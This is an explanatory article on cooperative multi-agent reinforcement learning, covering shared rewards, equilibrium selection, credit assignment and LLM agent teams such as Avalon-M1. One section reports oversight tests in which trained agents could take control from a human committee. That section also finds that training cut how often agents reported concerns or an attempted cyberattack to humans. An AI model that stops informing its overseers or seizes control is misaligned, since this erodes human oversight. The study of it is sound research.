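# Cooperative multi-agent learning with shared rewards: when equilibrium computation matters

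## Shared rewards, equilibria and the best joint policy

In cooperative multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn to act together towards a common score. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a player on a simulated football team, or a program that sets some of a power plant's controls. Agents usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which each agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more of it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. When every agent receives the same reward, the group has a shared reward.

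Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest. But each agent controls only its own actions, and the value of those actions depends on what the others do. A team can therefore settle into a mediocre routine that no member can improve alone. Two agents that each learned a good routine with other partners can also fail when paired with each other. Game theorists call a routine that no member can improve alone an equilibrium, and computer scientists have proved that equilibria are hard to compute in many kinds of game. Whether those proofs matter for a team with a shared reward depends on what we want the team to find.

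### Common-payoff games

The simplest model is a game in which everyone acts once, at the same moment. It has n agents, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, and for each agent a payoff function uᵢ that assigns a number to every joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, defines a common-payoff game as one where uᵢ = uⱼ for all agents i and j. Other authors write "identical-interest game", "common-reward game" or "team game" for the same thing. One function u then serves for everybody, and with two agents it fits in a table with one number per cell:

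| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 6 |

For example, two robots might need to tune to the same radio channel, where channel A is faster than channel B. Their shared reward is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose different channels.

A policy in a one-shot game is a probability for each action, and a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is one policy per agent. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a cell is the product of the individual probabilities. If agent 1 plays A with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the expected payoff in the example is

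u(p, q) = 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q).

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy π that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy, so u(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ u(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other agents. Each agent's policy is therefore a best response to the others. The best joint policy is one that maximizes u.

The best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some agent could raise its own payoff by changing only its own policy. Since all agents have the same payoff, this change would produce a joint policy better than the best one, which is a contradiction. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit the observation to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose 1972 work on the theory of teams is about how people with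 the same goal but different information should make decisions.

The best payoff never requires randomising, either. The expected payoff of a joint policy is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. So every finite common-payoff game has an equilibrium in which each agent plays a fixed action, whereas rock-paper-scissors has none. Scanning the table for its largest entry finds such an equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table. That is quick for two agents, but ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, and thirty have about 206 trillion.

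### The three equilibria of the matching game

Both agents playing A is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers the shared reward from 10 to 0. Both playing B is also an equilibrium, because switching alone lowers the reward from 6 to 0. Since (B, B) is an equilibrium but not the best joint policy, the converse of the Marschak–Radner observation fails.

In the third equilibrium, both agents randomise. An agent will do this only if both its actions earn the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would do better by always playing the better one. When agent 2 plays A with probability q, agent 1 expects 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B. These are equal when 16q = 6, so q = 3/8. The game is symmetric, so agent 1 also plays A with probability p = 3/8. The expected payoff is 10 × 3/8 = 3.75, and the agents choose different actions 47% of the time.

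The better action gets the smaller probability because each agent's mix has to leave the *other* agent indifferent, and a match on A is worth more, so a smaller chance of it suffices. A small change in either agent's mix breaks this indifference. If agent 2 plays A with probability 0.4, agent 1 earns 4 from A and 3.6 from B and should switch to A altogether; at 0.35 it earns 3.5 and 3.9 and should switch to B. If the two agents have to use the same probability p, their payoff is 16p² − 12p + 6, which is lowest at p = 3/8, the mixed equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues describe the same situation with two self-driving taxis that must both go to the same place. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, and a local minimum among the policies that the taxis could share.

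So a team that has reached an equilibrium here may earn 10, 6 or 3.75. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium does not show how far the team is from its best payoff. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard version of this measure, the Nash gap, which is the largest gain any agent could make by changing only its own policy. If both robots toss fair coins, they earn 4 on average, and either could raise that to 5 by always playing A, so the gap is 1. At (B, B) the gap is 0, although the team earns 4 less than it could.

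There is also no general limit on how far the reward at a bad equilibrium can fall below the best joint policy's. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-action game in which matching on the first action gives a reward of 0, matching on the second gives K, and a mismatch gives −P. For any positive P, both agents choosing the first action is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 0 to −P. K can be as large as one likes. The example proves that arbitrarily large gaps are possible, but it doesn't establish how often learning agents end up at the equilibrium with reward 0.

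### The contrast with mixed motives

Most research under the name "cooperative AI" concerns a different situation. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the agenda that launched the field, place games on a scale from pure common interest to pure conflict, with a broad middle of mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. (Their "pure common interest" is slightly wider than a common payoff, as it only requires that payoffs rise and fall together.) Trust, deception and commitment become problems in the middle of the scale. According to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, the field focuses on that middle partly because most real interactions belong there, and partly because the fully cooperative case is expected to be addressed anyway for commercial reasons. The proof above fails for mixed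 motives because a deviation can help the deviator and hurt the group. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, show that a little conflict can be enough to make the best outcome unstable. In their example, two agents each pick a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent earns that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. At (7, 7) both earn 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. Its partner then has reason to undercut it, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both earn 2. With a shared reward, no agent can gain by deviating from the best joint outcome, but the agents may still have trouble reaching it together.

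### Sequential problems and partial views

Robots in a warehouse act many times, and what they do now changes what they can do later. If every robot sees the full state, this is a Markov game with one shared reward function. A central controller that chose every robot's action would then face an ordinary single-agent problem in which each action is a joint action.

Usually each agent sees only a part. The standard model for that case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which in Garrido-Merchán's notation consists of:

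- a set of agents N, a set of world states S, and a distribution b₀ from which the first state comes;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation rule Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the agents then receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ), of which agent i sees only oᵢ;
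- one reward function R(s, a, s′) for everybody, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy πᵢ now maps everything agent i has seen and done so far to probabilities over its next action. The value of a joint policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]. Nash equilibrium and best joint policy are defined as before, with J replacing u. The Marschak–Radner argument also still applies because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, one can turn a sequential game into a one-shot game by treating each complete contingency plan as a single action. The resulting table is enormous, which suggests why planning in Dec-POMDPs is so hard.

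Garrido-Merchán gives a small one-step example. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. Both score 10 if they enter the right door together and −10 if they enter the wrong one together. If they split up, both receive a penalty. Each rescuer has four deterministic plans (always left, always right, follow the signal, do the opposite), so there are sixteen possible pairs. With a penalty of 2, both should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the best plan is to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. A controller that saw both signals would score 6.0 in either case.

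The second version also has a poor equilibrium, in which both rescuers follow their signals at a penalty of 20. If one rescuer's signal points left, its partner will go left with probability 0.68, so going right would raise the chance of a split from 0.32 to 0.68. Neither rescuer has reason to change its policy alone, so the team stays at −0.4, although a different joint policy would give it 0.

### Planning and learning

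Everything so far has assumed that someone knows the game. Planning means finding a good joint policy from a full description of the game. In learning, the agents start without that description and find out what their actions are worth by trying them. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer note in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that game theorists normally assume the players know the whole game, whereas learning agents typically do not know even their own reward function. Each agent sees only the rewards and observations it receives. In a common intermediate case, a simulator can generate sample outcomes on request, but nobody has written down the probabilities behind them.

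Even in the matching game, a planner can read the table and pick the cell containing 10, while a learner that tries A receives 10 or 0 depending on what its partner did. Over many trials, the learner's estimate of A settles near 10q. This estimate depends on the partner's habits as much as on the game, and it changes whenever the partner learns something. A method that is exact for planning may need knowledge that no learner has, and Garrido-Merchán calls confusing the two settings the most common confusion in the area.

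Proofs of computational hardness usually concern planning, where the input is a description of the game. Learning offers no general way around this hardness. If a game is easy to simulate from its description, a planner could run a learner in the simulation and use its output as the answer, so a learner that was always fast would also give a fast planning method.

### Three tasks

People who speak of "solving" a shared-reward problem may have any of three things in mind.

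1. *Finding some equilibrium.* In the matching game (A, A), (B, B) and the 3/8 mixture all count. Albrecht and colleagues describe how to check a candidate: hold the other agents' policies fixed, compute the best response of the remaining agent, see whether it earns more, and repeat for each agent in turn. That replaces one problem with n agents by n problems with one agent each.
2. *Finding the best joint policy.* Only (A, A) counts. Whoever finds it has also found an equilibrium, but the check just described cannot tell it from (B, B), because it never considers two agents moving at once.
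3. *Getting separately built agents to choose compatible policies.* Here success belongs to a pairing. If one developer's robots learned to use channel A and another's learned channel B, a mixed pair scores 0, although both teams were in equilibrium at home.

With payoffs of 10 and 6, two developers who know the game and trust each other's competence can still meet at A, because there is only one best cell. If the 6 becomes a 10, as in an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the game has two best joint policies worth 10 and a mixed equilibrium worth 5. The developers can then pick different channels even if each solves the second task perfectly. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with two agents that score 1 for sending the same symbol. One training run settles on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Both conventions earn a perfect score, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either,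 but a pair with one agent from each run scores nothing.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that the remaining difficulty in cooperative learning is selecting an equilibrium, not computing one. That seems right for games whose full payoff table a computer can read. It is less clearly right for a large team or a long-horizon Dec-POMDP, where there are too many joint policies to list and computing an equilibrium is very hard even before the agents have to agree on one.

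## How a group of agents comes to have one reward

Software agents have no payoffs until somebody writes a reward function, so a shared reward is a design decision. Usually one owner cares about one outcome and scores the whole team on it. Several owners can agree to train their agents on a combined score, and a designer can give a machine the same payoff as the person it serves.

### One owner, one outcome

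Factories are a typical case. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) point out in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* that each machine or vehicle acts on what it can sense nearby, while the quantities that matter, such as throughput and the amount of unfinished work, describe the whole plant. Rewarding each machine for its own output could encourage it to send the next machine more work than it can handle. A plant-wide reward removes that conflict but makes it hard to work out how much each agent's actions contributed to the shared reward, a problem called credit assignment. A poor dispatching choice may show up only later, as congestion somewhere else. When output falls, every machine receives the same lower reward, including those that did well.

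The owner also has to combine several aims into one number. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt list energy use and carbon emissions alongside throughput and lateness, so the owner must decide how much extra lateness to accept for each tonne of carbon saved. Once the owner has set that rate, the agents have no conflict over it, even if it is a bad rate.

In games, the rules often define the shared reward. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which nobody sees their own hand, the players share a single score of at most 25.

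### Agreed payoffs and assistance games

Two companies with different interests can agree on a welfare function, a rule that combines their payoffs into one number, and train all their agents on it. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's two-part service, undercutting drives both agents down to quality 0. If both agents instead receive the sum of the two payoffs, an agent that undercuts its partner at (7, 7) lowers the sum from 18 to 16, so it has no reason to undercut. However, the sum is always twice the lower quality plus 4, so at (0, 0) neither agent can raise it alone. Every pair of equal qualities from (0, 0) to (7, 7) is now an equilibrium, with sums from 4 to 18. The agreement removes the conflict of interest but leaves a problem of equilibrium selection. It also depends on the companies accepting the same weights on their payoffs and trusting each other to train on the agreed sum.

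In an assistance game, a person and a machine both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff depends on. The machine has to infer this from the person's behaviour, and the person may act partly to inform the machine. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

For example, a person wants tea or coffee with equal probability, the right drink is worth 1, and pointing at a drink costs 0.1. If the person points at the drink they want and the machine brings it, the two earn 0.9. If the machine always brings tea and the person never points, they earn 0.5 on average, and neither can do better by changing alone. They would also earn 0.9 if the person pointed at the *unwanted* drink and the machine brought the other one. An assistance game can therefore have poor equilibria and arbitrary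 conventions, like any other common-payoff game. The model defines the payoffs as identical, but whether a real machine pursues the person's payoff depends on how its builders trained it.

### Avalon-M1: one number for up to nine agents

Language models also increasingly work in teams, and whoever gives a team a task usually judges the final result. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) describes a team trained on that result alone. One agent, the "CEO", receives the task and can hire up to eight specialists, assigning them roles such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full records. They all run the same 120-billion-parameter model, so a specialist differs from the CEO only in its instructions, its tools and what it has read so far. Training took 200 steps and used 147 environments, most of them in software, science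 and finance.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the whole organisation. Its return is the plain sum of every reward that any agent triggered:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Σₜ rᵢₖₜ

Here i indexes the rollouts, k indexes the agents' records in each rollout, t indexes the tokens (word fragments) in each record, and rᵢₖₜ is the reward at that token. If an engineer's code earns 3 points and a tester's later fix earns 1, all the agents share a return of 4.

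The model attempts each task 16 times, and the training algorithm compares the returns. In the standard form of this method, the advantage of rollout i is its return minus the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If Aᵢ is positive, training makes every token that any agent wrote in that rollout more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The same number applies to the CEO's plan, to one specialist's bug fix and to another's pointless message. Nothing in the calculation estimates who helped. (Zarov and colleagues use a more risk-averse formula for tasks about growing wealth. They also add small penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows.)

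A shared return alone gives the agents no reason to work in parallel, since a slow success earns as much as a fast one. Zarov and colleagues therefore count only the reward the organisation earns before a time limit. This limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score across 16 held-out benchmarks and four team sizes from 46.3% to 51.8%. With up to eight hires, the trained model beat its own single-agent mode on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. But an organisation also writes far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues added two baselines. In one, a lone agent must keep working until it has written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents work without contact, and the same model then picks one of their answers.

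| Benchmark | One agent | Up to eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
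| KellyBench (betting, return on bankroll) | −4.4% | −22.8% | – | – |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, a single agent with the larger token budget achieved about four fifths of the same gain. The organisation beat eight separate attempts by less than a point on average. It had a clearer advantage in speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that it took about a third as long as the agent with the larger budget and less than 60% as long as the separate attempts.

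Some of the losses are small. The organisation solved 12 of the 51 tasks in the coding benchmark and the single agent solved 14. On Terminal-Bench the gap is six tasks out of 89. But in the betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the organisation lost 23%. A CEO that can hire eight specialists can also hire none and do the work itself, so the organisation's best joint policy should score about as well as a single agent on every task. Where the organisation did clearly worse, training had not found that policy, and the penalty for unused hires may have steered training away from it.

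Training seems to have taught the model to work in this kind of organisation. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base, scored 2.7 points lower on average with eight hires than alone in the same software, though the software may simply have been unfamiliar to it. Avalon-M1 also shows that a team of this size can learn without any estimate of individual contributions, but such estimates might still have helped. The recipe relied on very large batches, starting at 200 groups of 16 rollouts per step, and Zarov and colleagues doubt that it would scale on its own to hundreds of agents.

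### Training only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also runs as a team, in which an orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands them to subagents that work in parallel. Kimi's website lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives latencies up to 4.5 times lower than with a single agent. Training updates only the orchestrator's parameters and leaves the subagents frozen. According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi's developers chose this approach because credit assignment was ambiguous and joint training was unstable.

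Freezing the subagents turns a multi-agent learning problem into a single-agent one. The orchestrator looks for a best response to fixed partners, so the question of which equilibrium several learners will reach no longer arises. But the result is at best a good orchestrator for those particular subagents. In the channel-matching game from the previous section, a learner whose partner is frozen on channel B will learn to play B and earn 6, although 10 is available. Similarly, a new style of instruction might increase the reward only if the subagents also learned to read it, and training the orchestrator alone cannot find that combination.

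*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its subagents together on complete rollouts of research tasks, but assigns the team's advantage to the subagents according to how much their reports contributed.

### Rewards for individual contributions

An identical reward for everyone is only one option among many in work on language-model teams. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, assigned a reward type to 51 entries in a curated collection. Ten use a shared reward and 15 a hybrid, and most of the rest reward particular agents, roles or steps. (The collection is a selection, so these are not shares of the whole field.)

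MAGRPO and MAPoRL, two earlier methods for training language models to collaborate, illustrate the choice. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGRPO as cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and treats it as an outcome-based method. Zarov and colleagues cite MAPoRL as evidence that models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately. MAPoRL rewards both correct answers and discussion that corrects or persuades other agents. If the bonus for persuading goes to the agent that persuaded, the agents' payoffs differ, and an agent may gain from arguing when agreement would serve the team better.

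Chen and colleagues' own method rewards a message for how much it informs the listeners. Their agents see different parts of a table of ratings and must pick the best option. For each agent, a program calculates the probability P that the correct option is best, given what that agent knows, and sums −log₂ P over the team. The reward for a message is the amount by which it lowers this sum. A fact that raises P from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners earns two bits, and repeating a fact that everyone knows earns nothing. With three small language models, this training led to a higher total score on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks than training on the team's outcome in the same environment.

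He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared individual, team and contribution-based rewards directly, also in November 2026. Copies of a model with 4 billion parameters search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other, and the group hands in every pair that any member reported. The group's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are right) with recall (the share of all contradictions that the group found). "Own success" pays each agent for its own list, and "team reward" pays every agent the group's score. "Shapley credit" is based on each agent's average marginal contribution:

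φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of agents that leaves out agent i, and v(S) is the score that the agents in S would get for their pooled claims. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in S come before agent i if all N agents arrive in random order.

He and colleagues illustrate the three rules with a simpler score. There are four contradictions, and each correct pair adds 0.25 while each wrong pair subtracts 0.0625. Agent 1 reports two correct pairs, agent 2 reports one of those pairs and a wrong one, and agent 3 reports three wrong pairs. Their pooled reports score 0.5 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Team reward gives 0.25 to every agent, including agent 3. Own success gives agents 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 0.5, 0.1875 and −0.1875, crediting both agents 1 and 2 in full for the pair they share. Shapley credit splits the 0.25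 for that pair between them, giving 0.375, 0.0625 and −0.1875, which add up to the group's 0.25.

For the actual training, He and colleagues gave the team's score a weight of one quarter and the Shapley share the rest, and passed part of each positive share on to teammates whose messages the agent had cited. After 40 training steps in groups of four, they tested the agents on new documentation:

| Reward in training | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
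|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 10.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% |
| Own success | 12.2% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 15.9% | 49.7% | 20.1% |

Rewarding each agent for its own success more than doubled the F1 of an agent working alone, but groups of agents trained this way performed worse than untrained groups.

The low precision under team reward is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because adding a claim raises expected F1 whenever the claim's probability of being true exceeds half the current F1. A group with an F1 of 10.5% therefore gains from any guess with more than about a 5% chance of being true. Team reward left F1 roughly unchanged for groups of four and lowered it for groups of eight. Shapley credit clearly raised F1 for groups of four, but for groups of eight the result was only 0.6 points higher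 than with no training.

This experiment used one small model on one type of task, and each training step used 64 rollouts, while Avalon-M1 used at least 3,200. The difference in rollouts probably helps explain why an undivided team reward worked for Avalon-M1 and achieved so little here, because with few rollouts it is hard to separate the effect of one agent's behaviour from the noise its teammates add.

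### When individual credit changes the game

Shapley credit adds up to the team's score, but the agents no longer have a common payoff, and this can make the best joint policy unstable. Suppose two agents each choose one document to read. Document X holds findings worth 10 and document Y findings worth 4, and a second reader of the same document adds nothing. With a shared reward, the agents do best by reading different documents, which gives the team 14, and neither has reason to switch. With pure Shapley credit, the reader of Y receives 4 but could get 5, half the value of X, by switching. In the only equilibrium, both agents read X and the team gets 10.

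Mixing in the team's score helps if its weight is large enough. Under He and colleagues' formula without citations, the weight would have to be at least one third in this example, but they used one quarter. Their agents share one policy, but training still adjusts each agent's tokens according to that agent's own credit, so the same incentive applies.

A *difference reward* avoids the problem. Agent i receives Dᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ, where R is the team's score and R₋ᵢ is the score the team would have had without agent i. The agents still receive different numbers, but in a one-shot game agent i cannot affect R₋ᵢ, so any change in its behaviour changes Dᵢ by as much as it changes R, and the equilibria are the same as with a shared reward. In the example, the reader of Y receives 14 − 10 = 4 and would receive 10 − 10 = 0 after switching to X. In longer tasks teammates react to one another, so R₋ᵢ is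 harder to define, and computing it may require a second run without the agent.

An individual reward preserves the team's equilibria if a change in one agent's strategy raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's. Rewards for an agent's own success, persuasion bonuses and Shapley shares can all violate this condition.

### What the task reward leaves out

A shared reward aligns the agents only with what the designer scored. Zarov and colleagues ran three simulated oversight scenarios at ten points during Avalon-M1's training, with 30 runs each time. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none of the 2,400 agents did. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported concerns to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards, agents sent a report or petition to humans in at most 7% of runs. In the second scenario, teammates pressed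 the agents to join a cyberattack. The agents refused throughout, but the share of runs in which one alerted the human evaluations team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero from step 186 onwards.

In the third scenario, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every checkpoint. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, rose back to 68% and ended at 53%. The overall change was not statistically significant.

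Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined in the first two scenarios because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. Long training on task rewards might have the same effect on an agent that works alone. A single-agent run on the same environments with the same computing power would help show whether it does, but they lacked the resources for one.

Training on a shared reward didn't make the agents better at coordinating when each had its own payoff, either. In an eight-agent stag hunt, hunting the stag gave the highest payoff if at least six agents took part, while hunting a hare guaranteed a smaller one. During training, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. They increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that too few others would join, but their reasoning did not become more selfish.

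## How independent learners settle on a worse equilibrium

Agents that share a reward can also settle on a safe option, even though none of them gains from it. During learning, each agent judges its actions by the rewards they yield with partners who often act at random. An action that yields a high reward only when the partner matches it can then look worse than a mediocre action that yields some reward almost regardless of what the partner does. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces two small games in which this happens.

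### The climbing game

Their agents use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In a one-shot game that the agents play repeatedly, each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) for each of its actions. After playing a and receiving reward r, it updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Q(a) therefore tracks the average of recent rewards for a. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). At a high temperature T the choice is nearly random, and as T falls the agent settles on the action with the highest estimate. An agent that learns only from its own actions and rewards is an independent learner. It treats its partner as part of the environment, even though the partner is learning too.

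The climbing game has these payoffs. The averages assume a partner who plays all three actions equally often:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is (a, a), but early in training an agent that plays a loses 30 whenever its partner plays b. Both agents find that c has the best average reward and move to (c, c), which gives them 5. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. Agent 2 then switches to b as well, which raises the reward to 7. (b, b) is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets at most 6. The agents in Claus and Boutilier's simulation took this route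 and stayed at (b, b).

If the agents had started at (a, a), neither would have had reason to leave as long as each explored less than about half the time. But to make a attractive from (b, b), one agent would have to play a at least 73% of the time while the other still played b, and almost every one of those attempts would lose the team 30.

Seeing the partner's actions does not help much by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe what the partner did and learn a separate value for each of the nine cells. But to choose an action, the agent weights these values by how often its partner has played each action, so it gets nearly the same averages as an independent learner. They proved that both kinds of agent almost surely end up at some equilibrium if exploration and the learning rate decline suitably. The proof does not establish which equilibrium they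 reach or how long it takes.

### The penalty game and the speed of cooling

The second game has two best joint actions, and a penalty k if the agents aim for different ones:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, actions a and c each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and b earns 2/3, so b looks best once the penalty k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30 and b averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents reached an optimal joint action less often as the penalty grew.

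The outcome also depends on how quickly exploration fades. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran independent Q-learners on this game at k = −100 for 3,000 plays. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor after every play:

| Factor per play | Plays between temperatures 25 and 0.4 | Runs that found a best joint action |
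|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 410 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 820 | 84.0% |
| 0.997 | 1,240 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 350 | 73.4% |

The middle column, which is not from their paper, suggests why. If agent 2 plays a with probability x and c with probability y, then a is worth 110(x − y) more to agent 1 than c. So if one agent starts to favour a slightly over c, the other has a reason to do the same. A rough calculation shows that this preference reinforces itself at temperatures between about 25 and 0.4. Above that range the agents choose too randomly to respond to each other's preferences, and below that range they have nearly stopped trying a and c. The success rate rises with the time spent in the range. The slowest schedule did worse because it was still at a temperature of 12 when the run ended. Starting at a temperature of 500 or 100 with a factor of 0.995 doesn't change the time spent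 in the range, and the success rate was again about 85%.

Slow cooling helps here because the two best cells are symmetric, so any chance preference favours one of them. The climbing game has no such symmetry, and even with the best settings Matignon and colleagues found, plain Q-learning reached (a, a) in only 16% of runs.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation, a term from work on evolutionary algorithms. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others. It can occur without penalties. In one of their examples, the pair earns a shared reward of 10 for (a, a) and 0 for every other combination with a. It earns 5 for (b, b), 7 for (c, c) and 6 for mixing b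 with c. The average rewards are 3.33 for a, 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, so learners drift to (c, c) and give up 3 points.

Wei and Luke say that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, and suggest that researchers overlooked it because they tested on smaller games. The three-action requirement is nearly right for two agents. If each has only two actions, averaging cannot make both agents favour the worse equilibrium, because adding their comparisons together cancels the two mismatch payoffs and leaves a sum that favours the better one.

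With more agents, two actions are enough for independent learners to settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose five agents earn 10 if all of them play A, and otherwise earn 1 for each agent that plays B. Everyone playing B is an equilibrium worth 5. If the other four choose at random, A is worth 2.63 on average and B is worth 3, so all five agents start to choose B more often, which makes A even worse relative to B. In a large team, the other agents are unlikely to all try A at once.

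### Ignoring bad results

The most direct remedy is to stop averaging. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, from 2000, replaces the update with

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r),

so an agent remembers only the best reward that each action has ever produced. A low reward counts as the partner's mistake. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, and both agents choose a. In a sequential problem, r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u) takes the place of r, where s′ is the next state and u ranges over the agent's actions there.

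In the penalty game, actions a and c would both get an estimate of 10, and the agents might pick different ones. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a second rule: an agent changes its preferred action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. If the agents first get 10 by playing (a, a), they both adopt a at the same time. When they later discover that c can also produce 10, neither switches, because the estimate for c is no higher than the estimate for a.

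The method finds a best joint policy whenever rewards and transitions are deterministic. It breaks when they are noisy, because a lucky draw looks the same as a cooperative partner. In a standard noisy variant of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the best reward ever seen for b is 14, which beats the 11 for a. Matignon and colleagues measured how often several methods found the best joint action, over 500 runs each:

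| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, (b, b) noisy | Climbing, all cells noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

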